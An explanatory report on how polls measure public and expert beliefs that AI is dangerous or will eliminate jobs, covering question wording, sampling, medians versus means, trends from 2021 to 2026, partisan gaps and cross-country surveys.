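# What the public and experts believe about AI danger and job loss, and whether either belief is a consensus

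## The two beliefs and how surveys measure them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which usually require human intelligence, such as translating a text, diagnosing a disease or writing a computer program. Researchers have polled people about it since the 1970s, and two beliefs recur. One is that AI is dangerous, and some people think it could wipe out the human race. The other is that AI and robots will leave fewer jobs for people. The share of people who report either belief depends heavily on the question, and an honest pollster can get a large number or a tiny one from the same group by changing the wording.

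### What the claims are

"AI is dangerous" can mean that AI does some harm, such as helping fraudsters, that it could cause a catastrophe that kills a great many people, that it could end humanity, or that it probably will. Agreeing with a weaker claim doesn't show that someone agrees with a stronger one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% believes that AI could end humanity but almost certainly won't. On a survey, that person and someone who worries only about scam calls would both tick "AI is dangerous".

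Extinction risk usually covers two outcomes: AI kills all humans, or AI permanently takes away humanity's control over its own future. The research group AI Impacts combines both in one question when it surveys AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who expects humans to survive but permanently lose control would therefore count towards the total.

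Answers also depend on who the question says is at risk. In October 2025, 48.6% of the American adults surveyed for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. Since society is more or less made up of average Americans, the wording alone seems to account for the gap of about 14 points.

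The belief about jobs splits in a similar way. A person can expect to lose her own job, expect whole occupations to disappear, or expect total employment to fall. Occupations have disappeared before while total employment rose, and a person can predict either kind of loss without fearing for her own job. In a 2018 survey for the Center for the Governance of AI, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans whether they agreed that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate. About 27% agreed and 49% disagreed, though those who disagreed may include people who expect gains and losses to cancel out. Far fewer people thought they were likely to lose their own job to automation. In a Morning Consult poll from the same year, which Zhang and Dafoe cite, the share was 19% among people earning under $50,000 and 8% among those earning over $100,000.

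### Four things a question can measure

Pollsters can ask about the same claim in several ways. They can ask how worried people are, which depends on how bad people think the outcome would be as well as how likely they think it is. They can ask about likelihood alone, with answers given in words such as "unlikely" or "very likely" or as a numerical probability. They can also ask what priority people give the problem compared with others that compete for attention or money.

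A person with consistent views can score high on some of these measures and low on others. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction could tell pollsters that extinction from AI is unlikely, that it worries her because 5% is a high chance of everyone dying, and that the most important problem facing the country is the price of housing. One poll would count her as worried about AI, and another would count her as someone who considers it a minor issue.

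In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked survey respondents about AI failures in the military or in infrastructure that some people fear could kill 10% or more of all humans. About 37% of respondents saw a better than 60% chance that this problem would affect large numbers of people in the US within ten years, while 74% said it was very or somewhat important for companies and governments to manage it carefully.

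Asking for a number makes answers easier to compare, but people handle very small probabilities badly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample the odds of other events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The follow-up introduced the examples and the odds format together, so it doesn't show which had the larger effect. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts and practised forecasters.

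Surveys that measure how people rank AI among other risks either give them a list or ask them to name risks themselves. Zhang and Dafoe used a list of 15 global risks, of which each person rated five, and respondents rated AI among the less likely and less damaging. About 28% saw a better than 60% chance of widespread harm from AI within ten years, compared with 56% for extreme weather. The figure for far deadlier AI failures was higher, at 37%, which is hard to reconcile with the 28% if people meant both answers literally. Zhang and Dafoe advise against a literal reading because respondents may have drifted towards the middle option. *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) explains that open-ended questions, unlike lists, capture only the risks already on people's minds. It cites an earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory in which about 7% of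 American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI unprompted.

### Who answers

For a probability sample, the pollster randomly picks people to invite from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as the US postal service's file of home addresses. A volunteer (or opt-in) panel is made up of people who signed up, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for answers. The pollster then selects and weights the volunteers so that they resemble the population. For Zhang and Dafoe, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people, matched them down to 2,000 on gender, age, race and education, and weighted the result, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. Weighting can correct the share of graduates or pensioners, but not a difference of opinion between people who join panels and otherwise similar people who don't.

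In summer 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three randomly recruited panels and three volunteer panels, then compared the answers with high-quality official data on 28 subjects. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the randomly recruited panels and 5.8 for the volunteer panels. Pew attributes much of the volunteer panels' error to people who click "yes" to nearly everything. In the volunteer samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% or 2% in the randomly recruited samples.

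Careless clicking distorts a poll result most when the true share of people who hold a belief is close to zero. In December 2023 a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found a striking amount of Holocaust denial among Americans under 30. A few months later Pew's random sample found very little, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* recounts. Few people may sincerely believe a claim such as "AI will probably kill everyone" either, so a small percentage from a volunteer panel is suspect.

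Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy either. All three of Pew's random panels overstated turnout at the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that politically engaged people are more likely to take part. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that random samples are no longer a useful signal of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both kinds of survey, so they have a stake in the answer.

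Surveys of experts have a different problem. The organisers often invite everyone on a list, but the people who reply may not represent the rest. The response rate is the share of invited people who take part. A low rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. This is called non-response bias, and the organisers usually can't measure it because they don't know what the non-respondents think.

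*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example of self-selection. Before the event, at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers answering nearly the same question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Small changes of wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI existential risk are not a representative sample of any wider group.

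### Majorities, medians and means

A majority is more than half of respondents, while a plurality is the largest single group, even if it is less than half. Zhang and Dafoe found that in 2018, 41% of Americans supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and most of the rest were neutral. Supporters were a plurality but not a majority, so it would have been wrong to report that most Americans supported developing AI.

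Probabilities need other summaries. The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the mean is the arithmetic average. Suppose ten people estimate, in percent, the chance that AI will cause human extinction:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3. One person's answer makes up nearly half of the total. Without it, the mean drops to 9.2 and the median stays at 5.

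Six of the ten people put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, four put it at 10% or more, and one puts it above 50%. If a 5% chance counts as a real risk, a writer can truthfully report that most of the group sees a real risk, and also that almost nobody in it expects extinction. A writer who uses a 10% threshold can just as truthfully report that only a minority sees a serious risk.

Real experts differ at least as much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. When opinions are this skewed, the median describes a typical respondent better than the mean does, but it doesn't show the very alarmed minority who pull the mean up.

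### The first polls

The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes that poll and reports one that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to suppose that a machine could one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

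| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% |

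Respondents as a whole gave another 13% chance to "on balance bad", which brings the total for a bad result to 31%. Conference-goers weigh heavily in that figure because they supplied two thirds of the replies, and they had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The two more technical groups were much less pessimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents for answers and got three. Those replies gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three are too few to be strong evidence.

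Bostrom used the poll in his book *Superintelligence*, and in 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, responded with his own. He asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when machines would far surpass the best human brains. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked about timing rather than danger. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They were clearly right on this point, since only the "never" answers were evidence of how the fellows saw the threat.

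In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first large survey of researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation left out the topic so that people with strong views would not be more likely to respond. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks. The 5% can't be compared directly with Müller and Bostrom's 18%, which is a mean. Zhang and Dafoe report a 2016 mean of 9%, about the same as the 8% from the most-cited authors.

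The 2016 survey also shows how much asking about jobs can change the answer. Grace and colleagues asked most participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% after 122 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the later date makes little sense. Forecasts for single occupations were earlier: truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031, and surgery by 2053.

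Zhang and Dafoe asked the public similar questions in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019. Of the 2,000 American adults they surveyed, 34% expected highly capable machines to be harmful in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". About 27% expected a good outcome. The 12% is not directly comparable to the researchers' 9%, because each American picked one outcome while each researcher spread probability over all five. In the ten-person example, perhaps only the woman at 80% would have picked extinction, so the result would be 10%, although the group's mean is 16.3%.

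The same Americans had ranked AI low among global risks for the coming decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may not regard AI as a substantial global risk, or may fear its effects only in the longer run. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving within ten years, so if the second explanation is right, people must have expected the harm to come some time after the machines arrived.

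## Polls of the public about AI danger

Since Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, pollsters have worded questions about the end of humanity in many other ways. In 2025 and 2026 polls, the share of Americans who see a danger of that kind ranges from about a quarter to nearly three quarters.

### Five American polls

Three of these polls appeared in September 2026, while the heads of the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for slower development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how concerned adults were about a threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results of a poll on that risk by the London firm Public First for the news outlet Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is about AI models harming people of their own accord, a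 much weaker claim than extinction.

A year earlier, Yahoo and YouGov had asked about the destruction of humanity in a list of five statements, which appears in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. The lowest figure comes from a poll of registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine. Jain (2026) discusses the result in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

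| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico and Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
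| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most worry |
| Yahoo and YouGov, in Android Central | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults, online | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

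### How much the wording explains

The 73% includes everyone who was at least somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. Eight of the ten imaginary people in the previous section put the chance of extinction above zero, so up to eight could report some concern, although only one thinks extinction is more likely than not.

Poll results also depend on the answer options. The Politico poll offered several grades of risk, so its results could support three different, accurate headlines: 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, 37% see at least a significant risk, and 17% think it is almost certain.

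Poll results also depend on the verb in the question. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The next month, 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that AI poses risks to humanity and 22% disagreed, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. Posing risks to humanity is milder than ending it, and the figure for the milder wording was 15 points higher. The wording may not account for the whole difference, because the two firms also recruit people differently.

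YouGov had already checked whether its 46% was caused by the design of its questionnaire. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, asked about extinction after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about profound risks later. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, and it listed AI alongside eight other threats. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did. In the first poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, compared with 18% and 28% in the second.

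That is good evidence that the alarming run-up to the question did not produce the 46%, give or take the smaller poll's three points of sampling error. But YouGov kept the core wording, "how concerned are you", and both polls described the same outcome, so the comparison didn't test changes to the question itself, which cause the large gaps between polls.

Answers depend especially on whether the question sets a deadline. In the second YouGov poll, which set none, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans later that month, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next ten years. A person can think extinction is likely eventually but unlikely within 50 years.

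The hardest gap to explain is between 53% in the Yahoo poll and 27% in The Argument's. Both questions were about likelihood, and general concern about AI was steady between the two polls. "Destroy humanity" may suggest something short of extinction. Registered voters are also older than adults as a whole, and in 2023 YouGov found that people over 65 were half as likely as people under 30 to worry about AI ending humanity (30% against 60%). These differences might explain some of the 26-point gap, but hardly all of it.

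The list of statements in the Yahoo poll is a more likely explanation. More than half of the respondents called each of the five likely, including two that are hard to reconcile. Android Central reports that 61% thought it likely that AI will "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample called both statements likely. People who are unsure can do that sincerely, by giving each statement about even odds. Others probably lean towards agreeing with whatever statement they are shown. In a poll for *The Economist* in May and June 2026, YouGov (2026) showed Americans five statements about AI, some favourable and some critical, and majorities again agreed with most of them. The 53% is therefore probably the more inflated of the two figures.

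Many respondents to a Quinnipiac poll also seem to have heard a question about human survival as another way of asking how they feel about AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned about AI in general. Six months later, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. The total was only seven points lower, although one would expect far fewer people to worry about human survival than about AI in general. A general rise in concern about AI between the two polls could have hidden a larger difference, but the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed.

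They may also have been thinking of harm caused by people using AI, rather than by AI itself. When respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents that act on their own.

### Trends since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest American series of polls that repeat the same question, so changes in the answers can't be due to changes in wording. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the results for six years. Pew reports that the latest round, in the last full week of June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points.

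YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race. MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports the results from March and June 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives figures for September 2026 by political leaning.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
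|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
| 2022 | 38% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (November–December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (September) |

Nearly all of the increase in concern in Pew's polls came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern has stayed flat in the three years since, while AI has changed enormously. The share of respondents who are more excited than concerned has fallen from 18% in 2021 to 9% now.

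Fear of extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while Pew's measure stayed the same. The first poll may have caught a peak of publicity, because more than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 is only just larger than chance could produce, since each poll had a margin of error of about four points. Still, the difference between the two trends is evidence against the idea that people merely report their general mood about AI when pollsters ask about extinction. Their answers seem to depend in large part on mood and in part on news about extinction.

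YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% in a poll around the end of March 2026 (YouGov 2026). People were less pessimistic about their own lives. In the same poll, 28% expected AI to affect them badly and 31% expected it to affect them well. The words people chose to describe their feelings about AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. The share who chose "concerned" went from 49% (YouGov 2024) to 47%, and the share who chose "scared" went from 22% to 23%.

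Gallup (2026), which polls Americans on AI with Bentley University, reports that attitudes improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. YouGov's figures for early 2025 seem to conflict with this. Gallup asks about matters such as how businesses use AI, and people may have become more positive about those while becoming more pessimistic about society.

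The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center provides the best evidence of how opinion changed during 2026, because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, of whom 1,241 took part both times. Respondents came from a probability-based panel, unlike YouGov's volunteers. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years was 42% in the first wave and 39% in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

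### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction. By September 2026 a gap had opened, because concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

Other polls from that month also found more concern on the Democratic side, though the size of the gap varied. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The parties differ much less on whether AI will be bad for the country. In the summer wave of the Annenberg survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected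 a negative impact.

One possible cause is who has warned about AI and who has dismissed the warnings. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed a slowdown, while the best-known warnings come from the people who run AI companies. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in October 2026. Some liberals may have grown more worried about AI because Trump isn't worried, in which case part of the 61% reflects their opinion of him, but none of these polls can establish that.

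Most conservatives also take AI seriously. Ortutay and Sanders report that in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Concern about the speed crossed party lines.

### Worry and priority

The Argument's poll asked the same voters whether AI would cause extinction and which issues mattered most to them. Jain reports that 27% called extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all voters polled, 25% called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

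That leaves 27 − 25 = 2% of voters who did both, or about 7% of everyone who expects extinction (2 ÷ 27). The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the true share could be between about 4% and 11%. Even at 11%, roughly nine in ten people who think AI will probably wipe out humanity consider at least two other issues more important.

If 6% of all voters rank AI in their top two issues and 2% also expect extinction, then 4% rank it there without expecting extinction. That 4% is between 5% and 6% of the 73% of voters who don't expect extinction (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes this figure uncertain too, and its range overlaps with the range for voters who do expect extinction. On this evidence, voters who expect AI to end humanity are scarcely more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. About two thirds of the voters who do treat it as one must have other reasons, such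 as jobs or electricity bills.

Voters express more concern about AI when pollsters ask about it on its own. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Within a few weeks, then, pollsters found that 77% of voters considered AI regulation urgent and that 6% considered AI a top issue. These results can both be true because voters who picked AI as one of their top two issues had to leave out another, such as prices or healthcare.

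Few people also choose AI when polls ask them to compare causes of human extinction. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause. Nuclear war led with 42%, and AI came last of the five named causes with 4%. In August 2025, when YouGov (2025) let 1,128 people choose up to three causes, 16% included AI. The increase doesn't show a trend, because people with three choices can include causes they think are less likely. Comparing the 2025 choices with the worries that YouGov recorded in April 2023 is more informative.

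| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chosen among the three likeliest, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, but almost nobody picked aliens when the number of choices was limited, so some of the concern in the middle column is evidently very weak. Between the two columns, the figure for nuclear weapons drops by a sixth and the figure for AI by about two thirds. People appear to hold their worry about AI more firmly than their worry about aliens, but much less firmly than their worry about nuclear war. The polls were more than two years apart, but concern about AI was 43% in June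 2025, so time explains little of the drop.

The limit on choices also reverses the political pattern. In the 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. Climate change took up more of the Democrats' limited choices, with 56% of them choosing it, compared with 12% of Republicans.

Elections are a harder test of the public's priorities than polls. Before the congressional midterms of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In those contests, voters could decide something concrete. The result is much more consistent with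 the 6% than with the 77%.

### Other countries

Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a survey, published by Public First in June 2026, that compared how many people in each country expected AI to make society worse with how many expected it to make society better. The pessimists' lead was largest in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was at the opposite end, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links pessimism in rich countries to fears for office and entry-level jobs, and optimism in poorer ones to hopes of growth and wider opportunity. An American figure such as Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore not a reliable guide to world opinion.

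The survey covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 6% in The Argument's poll, which asked American voters about the issues that mattered to them at the time. A list of "top concerns" can also include more than two. People who named AI were often thinking of lost jobs or of criminals misusing it, but loss of human control was another common fear, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Concern about runaway AI therefore extends beyond the United States, although the pessimism about society is strongest in North America.

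### Shallow belief or helplessness

Some people who say AI will probably kill everyone still care more about other issues. One explanation is that they don't really believe it, and that they had no view until the pollster asked, made one up on the spot and soon forgot it. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that its own questions might draw out "pseudo-opinions" of this kind. In that survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI, while in the same month 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The answers about aliens, the contradictory answers in the Yahoo poll and the comparison within The Argument's poll also support this explanation. If people sincerely expected extinction, their priorities ought to reflect it to some extent.

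The other reading is that people do fear AI but see nothing they can do about it. Voters can act on that fear only if a candidate offers to reduce the danger, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party would handle AI better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done about the same job as Trump on AI regulation, compared with only 7% and 6% on immigration. People can't comfortably leave the matter to the industry either, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in Quinnipiac's September poll.

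This second reading also has a problem, because many people do see a remedy. In the same Quinnipiac poll, a large majority (86%) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. People who felt truly helpless would have little reason to call regulation urgent. But respondents may believe that the government could act and that their own vote won't make it do so.

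In message tests by Engagious, respondents supported six different AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so this support for regulation does not prove that the fear of extinction is sincere. People can also want safety standards because of scams, deepfakes or their children's homework.

There is better evidence that people have settled views of AI in general. Annenberg's researchers compared each person's answers in the two waves of 2026 with a correlation, which is 1 when everyone keeps the same relative position and about 0 when the second answer is unrelated to the first. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country, close to the 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, which is a question about their own behaviour. If people had invented their opinions about AI's impact on the spot, the correlation over four months would be much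 lower. The researchers did not ask about extinction, however, and people could be consistently pessimistic about AI while their belief that it will end the world varies widely.

Jain and his colleagues at The Argument suggest a reading between these two, in which the belief is sincere but theoretical, and will stay so until people see AI affect their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion. Americans had long disliked the idea of ending the constitutional right to it, but polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. If the comparison holds, the 6% could rise very quickly after an AI disaster. Distance in time may also matter, since a voter who expects extinction in 50 years can reasonably care more about this year's rent. Far more of Rethink Priorities' respondents expected extinction within 50 years than within ten.

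The evidence suggests that unease about AI is widespread and firmly held, but that the belief that AI will kill everyone is much less firmly held. It is not yet clear how much of that belief is sincere. Pollsters could find out more with fairly cheap changes to their surveys.

The simplest test of whether the belief is shallow would be to ask the same people the extinction question twice, a few months apart, as Annenberg did with its general question. If it is shallow, many of those who call extinction likely the first time won't the second time, and others will have switched to calling it likely. A pollster could also show half the sample the statement that AI will destroy humanity and the other half the statement that it won't. If clear majorities in both halves agree with the statement they see, much of the agreement comes from a habit of agreeing with statements. Offering the answer "I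 haven't thought about it" would show how many people have no view.

Pollsters could also test whether people who expect extinction give AI low priority because they feel helpless or because the danger seems distant. They could ask these people whether government action would reduce the danger, whether their own vote could bring that action about, and when they expect the disaster. If helplessness explains the low priority, people who think their vote matters should rank AI far higher than the rest. If distance explains it, people who expect the disaster soon should rank AI far higher. If neither answer affects the ranking, it becomes much more plausible that the belief in extinction is shallow. A stricter test would give each respondent ten dollars to keep or donate to one of several causes, and check whether those who call extinction likely give more to AI safety work than everyone else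 does.

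## Polls of the public about job loss

Most Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that they expect extinction. Pew Research Center asks whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% of adults said fewer, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). In Pew's 2024 survey of AI experts, 39% said fewer.

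### The American forecast

| Effect of AI on US jobs over 20 years | August 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 71% |
| Not much difference | 14% | 10% |
| More jobs | 5% | 5% |
| Not sure | 16% | 14% |

Since 2024, the share of people who expect fewer jobs has risen seven points, while the shares who expect little change or have no view have fallen. Optimists remain as scarce as they were then. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share who expect fewer jobs rose from 77% to 83%.

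People's tendency to agree with statements probably inflates some of the extinction figures, but it can't have produced this result, because Pew Research Center's question names both "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" and varies which comes first. Pew also recruits its respondents at random and lets them say they aren't sure.

The polling firm Verasight used the riskier format, a single statement to agree or disagree with, and got almost the same number. *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 68% of 1,000 American adults agreed that AI will cause widespread job losses for American workers in the next ten years. Of the whole sample, 26% agreed strongly and 42% simply agreed, while 21% were neutral and 11% disagreed. Verasight's statement is in one way easier to accept than Pew's "fewer jobs", because widespread losses can occur alongside just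 as many new jobs elsewhere, but it allows only half as much time.

The belief that AI will reduce jobs is also distinct from people's general feelings about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who expected fewer jobs rose by seven points, while general concern about AI in daily life barely changed. The distinction is even clearer in Park's figures by age.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
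|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

People over 65 are the most concerned about AI and the least likely to expect fewer jobs. Over the two years, concern and expectations of job losses both rose among people under 50, steeply among adults under 30 and more gently among those aged 30 to 49. The two did not move together among people 50 and over. Those aged 50 to 64, for example, became less concerned but expect job losses at least as often as before. This suggests that expecting fewer jobs is not just another way of expressing dislike of AI.

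In 2024, adults under 30 were less likely than middle-aged adults to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. By 2026, this belief was about equally common at every age below 65. Pew asked about the next 20 years, and young adults will be of working age throughout that period.

### Thirty-seven countries

Pew asked people in 37 countries how AI would affect the number of jobs in their country, and published the results in September 2026. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the medians: 46% expected fewer jobs, 13% not much difference and 9% more jobs, while 25% weren't sure. Lippert (2026) titled the findings *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, which is accurate but a weaker claim than "most people expect job loss".

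"Fewer jobs" is therefore the most common answer in the typical country, but its median share is 46%, so a majority expected fewer jobs in at most 18 of the 37 countries. The medians add up to only 93% because the middle country can differ from one answer to another. The median also counts small and large countries equally, so 46% is not the share of the world's people who expect job losses.

TechSpot also reports that people who expect fewer jobs outnumber those who expect more in 34 of the 37 countries. But in the rest of its article, Nigeria is the only country that leans the other way (27% more, 26% fewer), so the total should be 36. The most likely explanation is that 34 is the number of countries where "fewer jobs" was the most common answer, which excludes Nigeria as well as Thailand and the Philippines, where more people chose "not sure". Nigeria's one-point lead is too small to distinguish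 from a tie.

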